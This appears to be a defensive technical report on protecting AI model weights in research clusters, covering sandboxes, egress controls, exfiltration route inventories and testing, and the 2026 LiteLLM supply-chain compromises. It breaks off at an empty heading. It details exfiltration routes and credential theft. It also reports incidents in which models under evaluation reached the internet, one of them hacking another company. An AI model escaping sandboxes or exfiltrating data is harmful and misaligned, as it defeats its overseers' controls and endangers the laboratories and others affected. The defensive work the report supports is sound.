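# Which attackers sandboxing and network egress controls stop in AI research clusters

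## The controls, the attackers and the levels used to rank them

A research cluster is a group of shared machines on which the staff of an AI laboratory train, fine-tune and study models. Researchers submit programs, called jobs, that may run for minutes or months, and scheduling software assigns them to free machines. The same machines, or storage beside them, hold the weights of the laboratory's models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Laboratories protect the weights with sandboxes and egress controls. A sandbox is a confined environment that limits what a job can reach on its host machine and on the network. Egress controls are rules and devices that limit what data may leave the network, how much may leave, or where it may go.

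### Why research jobs run beside the weights

Much of the research needs the model weights on the cluster, although keeping them elsewhere would be simpler. Fine-tuning changes the weights, safety testing runs the model many thousands of times, and interpretability work examines its internal activity. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which describes the company's research supercomputers, puts unreleased weights first among the assets to protect, and adds that researchers need enough access to the machines to do their work. These aims conflict because research code is hard to predict. The owner of a payroll system can list in advance everything its programs need because the same ones run every month, whereas a research cluster runs code finished that morning, using libraries that strangers maintain. AI models now write some of this code, and OpenAI's *Pacing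 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a new requirement for stronger sandboxes around any job that runs it.

An owner can change a leaked password or revoke a leaked key, but cannot disable stolen weights, because a copied file works without any contact with the owner's servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that stolen weights are useful at once, whereas a stolen research idea helps only a thief with the computing power, data and engineers to act on it. A thief who takes weights also avoids the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of running the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, cites a training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce about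 750 words with a finished model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

RAND (2024) counts at least one irreversible leak of this kind, and perhaps two, involving models that were among the best of their day. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that large, heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, whose operators can be sent legal takedown requests. Such a request might slow the open use of a stolen model, but it does not recover the copy, and a state with its own data centers can ignore it.

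### Sandboxes

A job sends a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, every time it opens a file or makes a connection. These requests are called system calls, and a flaw in how the kernel handles one can give a job control of the whole machine, including every other job and file on it. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a job can reach. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, a 2020 comparison of the main designs, places them on a spectrum by how many functions they move out of the host kernel and into an isolated environment.

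A container gives a job a restricted view of the machine, without other jobs' processes, files or networks. It is secure only if the job cannot exploit the host kernel, which is a lot to assume because the job still calls the kernel directly. When Google released the gVisor sandbox, Google engineer Lacasse (2018) wrote that many security experts advise against plain containers for untrusted code. A filtered kernel adds a list of system calls that the job may not make. This works only if somebody has fitted the list to the job and the remaining calls have no exploitable flaw. gVisor's developers point out in its documentation that a single list loose enough for most programs has to leave most of the kernel exposed. A loose list is likely on a cluster where the programs change from day to day.

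gVisor itself is a second kernel, written from scratch, that runs as an ordinary program and answers the job's system calls in the host kernel's place; it assumes that no attacker holds working exploits for both kernels at once. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, which the processor's virtualization features separate from the host, and it assumes that the software managing the virtual machine and the hardware underneath have no exploitable flaw. Amazon has run its Lambda computing service on microVMs called Firecracker since 2018.

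Specialists disagree about whether gVisor or microVMs provide stronger isolation. OpenAI ran some higher-risk jobs in gVisor in 2024. By July 2026 it was using microVMs for AI agents, and its engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued in a talk reported by The Stack that microVMs are the better choice because a job that takes over its guest kernel still has to break through the virtual-machine software. gVisor's *Security Model* disputes this ranking, arguing that a virtual machine's security depends on what the host exposes to it and that the code imitating a hardware device can be more complex than a simple system call. Both designs force an attacker to chain at least two exploits. If the attacker has none, the choice between the designs matters much less than whether the job runs in one of them.

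Neither design does much to prevent side channels, which leak information through shared hardware, for example through the time a processor takes to fetch data that another program has just used. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) found that Firecracker adds no countermeasures of its own and relies on the host and guest kernels for them. gVisor's developers acknowledge the same gap.

A simpler limit, and a more important one on a research cluster, is that a sandbox protects the host machine from the job, but hostile code inside the job can still reach anything the job is configured to reach. If a fine-tuning job has the weights open, a malicious library in that job can read them without escaping the sandbox. The gVisor documentation states, "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture." Whether the library can then send the weights out of the cluster depends on which outbound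 network connections are available.

### Egress controls

Default-deny blocks all outbound connections except those explicitly approved, and it depends on all traffic passing through the point where the rule applies. An allowlist names the destinations that approved connections may reach, and it is safe only if none of those destinations will store or forward data for an outsider. In 2024, OpenAI described using both. It also connected to cloud services over private links where it could, to keep the list of internet destinations short. A short list is easier to defend because each entry may be an indirect route, meaning a way out of the cluster through another permitted service or machine.

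Researchers constantly install outside software, which default-deny alone would block. A package mirror is an internal service that fetches and stores this software so that jobs need not contact the internet. This protection depends on the fetched software being clean and the mirror having no exploitable flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models under evaluation reached the internet by exploiting flaws in shared internal infrastructure, which was a package proxy according to The Stack.

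An outbound data cap is a hard limit on how many bytes may leave the protected area in a given time. It relies on the weights being far larger than researchers' legitimate outbound traffic, and on every exit counting toward the limit. The first condition is plausible because the largest models' files run to terabytes. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them an extremely useful form of prevention that legitimate users would hardly notice, while others called them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work.

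An air gap removes every network connection between the protected system and the outside. Its protection depends on nobody carrying data across by hand and nothing hostile arriving with the updates that people have to carry in. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility close to this end of the range. The facility relies on data diodes, which let data through in one direction only, with limited connectivity and fixed software as the tradeoffs. Fixed software is workable for a facility that only runs finished models, but it would be much harder for a research team, whose work consists largely of changing the software.

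### Five kinds of attacker

Two properties separate the attackers that a research cluster has to face: the access they start with, and the effort they will spend.

A malicious dependency is outside software that does harm when a job uses it. It starts inside the job, with all of the job's permissions. The effort behind it ranges from one person's spare week to a government program. Careless staff start with ordinary accounts and put no effort into causing harm. An opportunistic insider is a staff member who takes what ordinary access allows, with little planning. A privileged insider can read the weights, or can change the controls, logs or permissions that protect them, and may plan for months. A state operator may start with no access, but has the staff and money to buy it, steal it or wait for it. It also has zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor and the defenders don't yet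 know about.

This report separates careless staff from insiders who mean harm because intention matters a good deal when judging technical controls. An on-screen warning may be enough to stop someone who is about to make a mistake, but it won't stop someone who has already decided to cause harm. Common usage groups them together. INSA, a US association of intelligence and security professionals, counts deliberate acts, accidents and stolen credentials all as insider threats, because the access is legitimate in each case.

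These five cannot be ranked neatly from weakest to strongest. A state can plant a malicious dependency that looks like any other bad package until it tries to leave the sandbox, when it may use a zero-day. A privileged insider may need no technical skill, because reading the weights is part of their work. Careless staff can leave a copy of the weights in a poorly protected place where a criminal finds it. An AI model that attacks its own sandbox during a test is also hard to rank, because it starts inside a job, as a malicious dependency does, but may find flaws that most human attackers would miss.

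### RAND's attacker categories and security levels

The most detailed public attempt to rank such attackers is by Nevo and colleagues (2024). They defined five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time, money and prior access behind an operation. They also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand attackers in the category with the same number. The 2026 RAND report on research ideas uses the same categories.

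| Category | People and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | No tools or access in place | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own tools, no access | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; insiders have far less | Up to $1 million; insiders have far less | Syndicates: major attack infrastructure, no access. Insiders: significant access | SL3 |
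| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the category of attacker assigned to its level. For SL5, RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim this, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach that level.

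The rankings rest on expert judgment. RAND's team interviewed 32 people, or 31 by the count in the report's conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The team listed 38 ways to advance a theft of weights and asked how likely a single operation in each category would be to succeed, on a scale that runs in equal steps from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (above 80 percent). The experts commented on draft scores over several rounds and then debated them in workshops. The team then generally assigned each security measure to the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the attack the measure counters.

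Five of the 38 rows bear directly on research clusters.

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromising code that the organization builds on | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Gaining digital access to an air-gapped network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

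The scores assume the victim is an average technology company with SL1 defenses, except where an attack targets a specific defense, so only the last row describes a well-isolated system. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker one step closer to stealing the weights. Each score describes the most capable member of its attacker category, so the 4 for zero-days under OC3 applies to a criminal syndicate and doesn't measure what a disgruntled researcher could do.

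The numbers are less certain toward the right of the table, because the experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but disagreed about OC4 and OC5. Some thought the SL3 defenses would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The score for compromised code may also be too low at the left of the table. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who consulted 20 experts, report that attacks through the software supply chain are feasible even for amateurs. But their scores concern the theft of research ideas, so the difference from 2024 is weak evidence of a trend.

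State operators fit clearly into RAND's OC4 and OC5 categories, and the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A malicious dependency can come from an attacker at any level from OC2 to OC5, and on the 2026 judgment from OC1 too. Careless staff have no category because they aren't attacking. RAND counts their mistakes, such as wrong settings and stray copies of the weights, as openings for attackers, and gives OC4 and OC5 attackers a score of 5 for exploiting the stray copies.

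Insiders fit the levels worst. RAND put them in OC3 with criminal groups because robust defense against either takes a comparable investment, though it acknowledges that the measures only partly overlap. The grouping is useful for budgeting but misleading as a description of the attacker. Each category is defined to include the capacities of the ones below it. This works for skill and money but not for access, because an intelligence agency may spend a year acquiring access that a researcher receives on the first day of work. An opportunistic insider may spend less effort than an OC1 amateur and still belongs in OC3. A privileged insider acting alone also belongs in OC3, but one recruited by a state is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation.

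RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2, although it called them one of the biggest risks to a system that meets that level. A laboratory can therefore reach SL2 and still have little protection against its own staff. RAND first includes insiders at SL3, where it asks for narrower interfaces to the weights and fewer people with access.

### Three meanings of "stop"

"Stopping" an attack can mean three things. A control *prevents* an attack if the attack fails even when nobody is watching. It *delays an attack until someone notices* if the attack would succeed given enough time, but the control slows it enough for defenders to detect it and step in. It *records an attack for later* if the attack succeeds but leaves evidence.

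Delaying a thief helps only if someone can respond in time. According to OpenAI's figures from August 2026, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces worrying activity by a model. For the most serious alerts, the teams on call then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the work. A control that delays a thief for a day leaves ample time for this response, but a ten-minute delay makes no difference unless someone happens to be watching.

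Recording is the weakest of the three for protecting model weights, because a later investigation does not undo the theft. The owner can still learn from the record that the model was stolen and which route to close, and recording can deter an employee who expects to still be there when investigators arrive. These benefits depend on the attacker being unable to edit the record, but a privileged insider may be able to.

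A control can rank differently against different attackers. An allowlist prevents a malicious package from contacting its author's server if that server is not on the list, but it may only log the upload when a researcher sends a file to a listed service.

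## Listing every route out of the cluster and testing it

An egress control covers only the routes that pass through it. Blocking unapproved traffic at the internet gateway doesn't stop data from leaving through a cloud storage account that jobs reach over a private link, or on a portable drive that a technician carries out. Anyone who builds or evaluates these controls therefore needs a list of every way data can leave the cluster before deciding what to restrict.

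US government guidance also calls for this kind of list. The National Security Agency's (NSA) *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) calls a network inventory "foundational" and names default configurations, insufficient segmentation and inadequate monitoring as problems that the agency's teams keep finding. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents, recommends mapping and restricting unauthorized channels, especially any that could carry copies of the weights. A laboratory may not have such a map until another control makes it necessary. Anthropic, for example, has said that capping its outbound data forced it to map its data flows.

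### Ten routes to start from

The list of routes out of the cluster obviously includes direct internet connections. The package mirror needs its own entry because it stays connected to the internet even when the jobs are not. Name lookups also belong on the list, though they are easy to forget. Before a program can contact a machine by name, it asks the domain name system (DNS) for the machine's numeric address, and each request is a short message that may travel to a server outside the cluster.

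Several more routes run through services that researchers use all day. Jobs read and write cloud storage and use the cloud provider's control interfaces to create machines, copy disks and change permissions. These interfaces matter even if they carry little data, because one short instruction can make the provider copy a very large file. Experiment trackers collect the results of training runs, and many accept files as well as numbers. Code hosts store the laboratory's programs, often on another company's servers. Private links connect the cluster to other networks, such as a second data center or an outside testing company, where somebody else sets the rules.

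The remaining routes depend on people: researchers' laptops, the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, and removable media. Even an air-gapped cluster has routes to list. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for an air-gapped network at SL5. The network may span several sites joined by encrypted links, and staff must carry the largest transfers of protected data on encrypted media. The draft leaves open whether long-distance links can be secured against state attackers.

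For each route, the inventory should record four facts:

- **Who can use it.** This includes the accounts that jobs run under, as well as the people.
- **Its maximum rate.** The relevant figure is the most the route could carry, since a thief has no reason to keep to normal traffic. It determines how long defenders have to respond.
- **Who can change its rules.** These people can open the route, and an attacker who takes over one of their accounts can open it too.
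- **Where its log is.** The entry should also name anyone who can edit the log.

### An illustrative cluster

Suppose a laboratory keeps 2 terabytes (TB) of weights on a cluster that 400 researchers use, and 1 TB of data leaves the cluster on a normal day. All the figures below are hypothetical. Each time is how long a route would take to carry all the weights at its maximum rate. For example, 2 TB is 16 trillion bits, which take 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

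| Route | Who can use it | Maximum rate | Time for 2 TB | Normal day | Who can change its rules | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct internet | All jobs, to allowlisted destinations | 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 50 GB | Network team | Internet gateway |
| Package mirror | All jobs | 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | Under 1 GB | Platform team | Mirror's request log |
| Name lookups (DNS) | All jobs | 1 Mbit/s | 6 months | Under 1 GB | Network team | None |
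| Cloud storage and control interfaces | Jobs and researchers with cloud accounts | 100 Gbit/s | Under 3 minutes | 600 GB | Cloud team, and the owner of each storage area | Cloud provider's audit log |
| Experiment tracker | All researchers and their jobs | 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 100 GB | Research tools team | Tracker's log, without file sizes |
| Code host | All researchers | 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 10 GB | Owner of each repository | Code host's audit log |
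| Private link to a testing company | Jobs in two projects | 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 200 GB | Network teams at both ends | Laboratory's end only |
| Researchers' laptops | All researchers | 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 40 GB | IT department | Login server |
| Administrators' network | 12 administrators | 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | Under 1 GB | The same 12 administrators | Server that they run |
| Removable media | 6 data center technicians | 4 Gbit/s | 67 minutes, plus the walk | None | Site security | Paper register |

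This laboratory would probably mention the allowlist at its internet gateway first, but that control covers only 50 GB of the 1 TB that leaves the cluster each day. Cloud storage carries 600 GB, and any researcher who owns a storage area can change who may read it. Tightening the allowlist further would do little while researchers can still do this.

OpenAI's alert targets, described above, allow up to an hour before a pause. Five of the ten routes could carry the full weights faster than that, so a log and an alarm on those routes would probably record the theft without stopping it. Name lookups would need six months to carry the weights but less than a second to carry a password, so their missing log matters despite the low rate.

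The table also has entries that technical measurements would not have produced. Twelve administrators control both the rules and the log for their own network, and the laboratory has no record of what happens at the far end of the private link. Filling in the last two columns usually means asking people. If nobody knows the answer, the laboratory has found a gap before running any tests.

### Indirect routes

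Looking at the routes one at a time misses the ways they combine. A more complete inventory is a diagram in which every machine, service and account is a point, with an arrow wherever one can send data to another. A way out is any chain of arrows from the weights to a point the laboratory doesn't control. A chain can carry data no faster than its slowest arrow.

In the illustrative cluster, a job can save a file to the experiment tracker. Suppose the tracker keeps its files in cloud storage, and the owner of the storage area has shared it with a collaborator at a university. The file can then leave the cluster without any job contacting the internet. The chain can move data no faster than the tracker's 1 Gbit/s, so the weights would take 4.4 hours, even though the cloud storage could transfer them in minutes. Each permission in the chain may have been sensible when granted, and three different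 teams may have granted them.

To find these chains, a defender takes each destination that jobs may reach and asks what it can contact, who can read the data it stores, and whether it will fetch or forward something on request. The defender then asks the same questions about each new destination until every chain either ends inside the laboratory or reaches the outside. Package mirrors need this check as much as storage does, as OpenAI's Hugging Face incident showed. Removing any one link breaks a chain, so the best place for a new restriction is often a link that many chains share.

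"No internet access" usually means that somebody has set a rule blocking the direct route from the jobs to the internet gateway. Data can still get out if the rule didn't take effect or if another route leads outside. Default-deny, which Anthropic now applies to all outbound traffic from its computing clusters, leaves fewer routes to check, but each approved exception still needs tracing.

### Test environments that were online by mistake

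In the best-documented failures of 2026, the route out was an open, direct internet connection rather than a long chain of permissions. Several AI companies ran models in test environments that they believed had no internet access. Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities for AI laboratories, had built the environments.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, the cause was a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic wrote in the instructions for each test that there was no internet access, but the machines had a live connection, and neither company knew. Anthropic began reviewing old test records on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and by the next day had found three cases, the earliest from April.

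In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which it had found only in August, raising the figure from three months to about seven. The first search had covered roughly 141,000 test runs but missed a set of records from environments that were also online. Staff found them while assembling material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and found no further cases as serious. An incomplete route inventory has the same weakness as the first search, because nobody tests a route that isn't listed.

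Other laboratories had also used Irregular's environments. Google's runs took place in May, and an Irregular spokesperson said the company had notified the affected laboratories in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google publicly confirmed its case on September 18. Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29 (OpenAI, 2026). Meta disclosed its case on August 5, according to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) that questioned Meta's sandboxing and real-time anomaly detection. Meta attributed the connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular (The Star, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Irregular's spokesperson said it was the same fault that Anthropic had already disclosed.

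The accounts differ on what went wrong. OpenAI and Meta described a misconfiguration, while Anthropic described both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the labs had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for evaluations that typically ran with internet access. If so, one side may have expected the setting. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the access as unintentional, but adds that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. Irregular traces the fault to a single test scenario, but Anthropic's first three cases came from three different scenarios, so it is unclear how widely the faulty setting applied. Under any of these explanations, a simple attempt to send data out would have revealed the connection.

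Irregular could have checked for the connection without reading its logs, because the connection was there from the start of each affected run. Irregular gives a fair reason why it was hard to notice a model using the connection in the logs. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway.

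By contrast, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access for an evaluation that started on July 25. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, according to OpenAI, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The tests differed in too many ways for a strict comparison, but a connection is easier to monitor when people know it is open.

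Anthropic ran its evaluations on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so the open connection did not expose its weights. On a research cluster, the same mistake could give a job that can read the weights a direct connection to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic had already concluded in its July post that checking every internet path before the evaluations began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

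### Sending dummy data by every route

The security team tests a route by trying to send harmless data out of the cluster and seeing whether it arrives. Control SC-7(10) in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalog of security controls, requires organizations to prevent exfiltration, meaning the unauthorized removal of data, and to run exfiltration tests at a frequency they choose. For a research cluster, a sensible minimum is to repeat the test after every change to a route's rules and also on a fixed schedule, because outside parties can make changes too. For instance, a cloud provider may alter a default setting, or a partner may reconfigure its end of a private link. Anthropic now asks outside testers of its unreleased models to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation.

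A test needs a file of random bytes with a label the security team can search for, and a machine the team owns outside the cluster to receive it. The transfer should start where a real attacker would, which for most routes means inside an ordinary job with ordinary permissions. A test from an administrator's machine may pass or fail for reasons that don't apply to jobs. The file's size should suit the route. In the illustrative cluster, 1 GB takes less than a second through the internet gateway but more than two hours by name lookups, so a megabyte is enough for testing lookups. If a control is supposed to recognize weights by their file format, the team also needs a dummy file in that format, filled with random numbers.

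The team then compares what arrived with what the logs recorded. For a route meant to be closed, this comparison has four possible results.

| Dummy data arrives | Attempt appears in the log | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The block works, and defenders can see attempts to get past it |
| No | No | The block may work, but the test may also never have reached it |
| Yes | Yes | The route is open, and an investigator could find out who had used it |
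| Yes | No | The route is open, and nobody would know |

Only the top row is a pass. The second row is easy to mistake for one, because a transfer can fail for reasons unrelated to the controls, such as an expired password or a receiving machine that is switched off. To rule these out, the team repeats the transfer from a place where it should succeed. If that fails too, the test was broken, and the team can't tell from it whether the route is blocked.

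Routes meant to be open can also fail a test. The cloud storage route fails if data reaches a storage area outside the laboratory's own accounts, if it travels faster than the recorded maximum, or if the log shows less data than the team sent. The experiment tracker in the table would fail the logging check because its log leaves out file sizes. Chains need their own tests, because each step can work as intended while the whole chain still leads outside.

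It also helps to keep the test secret from most of the people on call. If they know it is coming, the team learns whether the alarm works but not how long anyone takes to answer it. One senior person should know about the test so they can keep the responders from shutting down the cluster.

When a route fails its test, the team has to close it, search the logs for real transfers since the route last passed, and then run the test again. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise recommend verifying containment before an AI agent resumes work after an incident. Frequent testing shortens the log search. A laboratory that tests a route every week has at most about a week of logs to search, whereas Anthropic had to look back seven months.

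Dummy transfers find routes that are already open. Finding routes that take some effort to open requires an attacker's persistence, and AI models can help with this. Anthropic asks its outside testers to have the model under evaluation examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them, but they would use AI only where a model that went beyond its instructions could not harm critical systems. A research cluster that holds weights is unsuitable for such a test, so a laboratory would need to run it on a copy of the cluster's configuration, with dummy files in place of the weights.

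## Malicious software dependencies

Installing a package for a research job usually installs others too, because the installer also fetches the package's dependencies and their dependencies. Any of these packages may be malicious, including ones the researcher has never heard of. Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry where anyone can open an account and upload packages. The JavaScript equivalent is npm.

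### How hostile code arrives and what it takes

Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package, often with a name that resembles a popular one, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). A laboratory can avoid much of it by letting jobs install only approved packages. Approval helps less when an attacker takes over a widely used package. According to PyPI, attackers do this by exploiting a project's weakly protected release process or by stealing publishing keys from a developer who has installed an earlier malicious package. Attackers can use the stolen keys to compromise more packages, and then use those packages to steal more keys.

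Some attackers take longer, such as the one who planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, in 2024 after a long campaign to win its maintainer's trust (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*). In January 2026 the security company SafeDep demonstrated another slow method. Reviewers approve a harmless script that names a dependency but no version. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, which the script fetches on its next run. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that no reviewer could have caught this, because nothing malicious existed at the time of the review.

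Once inside, most of this code collects information and sends it out. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) found 4,350 malicious npm packages that sent data out, and 95 percent of them also had code for collecting it. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) reports that malicious packages collect keys for logging in to other machines, command histories, and environment variables, which are settings passed to a program that often include access tokens. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (2023) found that packages most often collected environment variables and public network addresses.

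Attackers seek credentials before data because a key is small, works from anywhere and may open data that the malicious package could not reach. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) cites a finding by CERT-EU, the security team of the EU institutions, that a campaign of this kind gave attackers access to a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 91.7 GB of compressed data. An attacker with an AI laboratory's cloud key may likewise be able to download model weights straight from cloud storage to a computer elsewhere. That traffic would not pass through the cluster's internet gateway, so an allowlist or data cap there would not affect it.

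### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a single interface to many companies' AI models. People install it 15 to 20 million times a week. Many get it indirectly, since agent frameworks and the experiment tracker MLflow can bring it in as a dependency.

The attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known flaws. On March 19, 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without specifying a version. It also ran the scanner in an environment that held the long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM, as the company's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explained in *Security Townhall Updates*. On March 24, the attackers used stolen credentials to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later.

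Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives approximately three hours. The best figure is PyPI's 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, because PyPI carried out the quarantine. PyPI received the first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine at 40 minutes would have come before any report. The download count also rules out 40 minutes, because PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the poisoned versions, and LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute would give only 68,000 installs across all versions in that time.

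The first poisoned version of LiteLLM ran its hostile code when a program used the affected part of the library. The second ran it whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that the malware gathered environment variables, login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and access tokens for Kubernetes, which is software that schedules jobs across a cluster. The malware encrypted this data and sent it to a domain whose name imitated LiteLLM's. It then installed a program that kept checking a second address for more code to run. If the malware found a usable Kubernetes token, it could also start highly privileged jobs.

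The malware was found quickly partly by luck. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed, and engineers investigating the crashes found the package. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that the attackers would have gone on stealing secrets unnoticed if their code had been better.

### Pinned versions

A pinned dependency is fixed to one exact version. Any job pinned to LiteLLM 1.82.6 was safe on March 24, and so was LiteLLM's official container image, which pins its dependencies. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs were unpinned and took the latest version.

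Pinning is reliable only if it covers indirect dependencies and identifies each file by its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. A lock file does both. The Trivy attack shows why the hash matters. Many automated builds run Trivy through a component hosted on GitHub, and the attackers moved 76 of that component's 77 version labels to malicious code. A build pinned to one of those labels would have fetched the malware under a familiar version number, which pinning to the hash of the original code would have prevented.

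Pinning protects a job only until somebody chooses a new version. A researcher who started a project at noon UTC on March 24 and created a lock file from the latest releases would have pinned the malware and recorded its hash. People on a research cluster often start new projects, so the cluster also needs a control on which versions they can choose.

### A mirror that holds new releases

A package mirror can withhold each release until it has been public for a few days. With a three-day delay, researchers installing LiteLLM on March 24 would have received an older version, and PyPI removed the poisoned releases well before the delay would have ended. Installers on researchers' own machines can apply the same delay, but PyPI's instructions include a one-line way to bypass it. A rule on the mirror is harder to bypass if default-deny egress rules block jobs from every other package source.

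The evidence for short delays is good. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks on npm and PyPI in which someone published malicious releases with stolen credentials. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases. Strictness matters because some installers by default accept a newer release when nothing older fits the request. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites an earlier count by William Woodruff, in which eight of ten attacks had a window of less than a week. Tanaka and colleagues found that seven days was also the most common choice among configurations that set a general delay in GitHub's update tool, at 64.3 percent.

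These counts probably overstate how well the method works, since they can include only discovered attacks. Santos-Grueiro also selected for stolen credentials, which excludes long-running operations like the one against XZ Utils. Datadog Security Labs recommends delays in *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), but expects some attackers to adapt by keeping their code dormant until the waiting period ends.

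Another objection is that a delay works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* makes this argument and proposes that registries hold every release before distributing it, which would also give maintainers time to notice a release they never authorized. The March attacks partly support both sides. LiteLLM's malware was discovered because it crashed machines that had installed it, so finding it might have taken longer if everyone had waited. But when the same group poisoned the telephony package telnyx three days later, reports from a pool of trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine in under four hours. A laboratory can help find malware by scanning packages while it waits. The sceptical post *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) adds that cooldowns also delay bug fixes, which is why the common update tools exempt security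 fixes by default.

The mirror must also delete releases that the registry withdraws, or it may keep serving malware that PyPI removed weeks ago. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that over 72 percent of reported malicious packages stayed on PyPI mirrors long after they were discovered. The mirror must cover build tools and container images as well as Python packages. SOCRadar, a security company, analyzed records of 2,188 organizations whose data the campaign may have exposed. For 95 percent of them, collection began during the Trivy stage, before the poisoned LiteLLM was published. These exposures are unconfirmed, but the dates suggest that a mirror for Python packages alone would have missed most of the campaign.

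The delay is still necessary when signatures are checked. On October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Jensen and Wang (2026) report in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the attacker got in with a key that LiteLLM had accidentally made public in May and never revoked. The signature was genuine, so the release would have passed a signature check. The container images were poisoned this time as well. But LiteLLM's staff noticed within an hour and a half and had the PyPI release frozen by 13:23 UTC, less than two hours after publication, so even a one-day delay would have kept it out.

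### A sandbox without standing credentials

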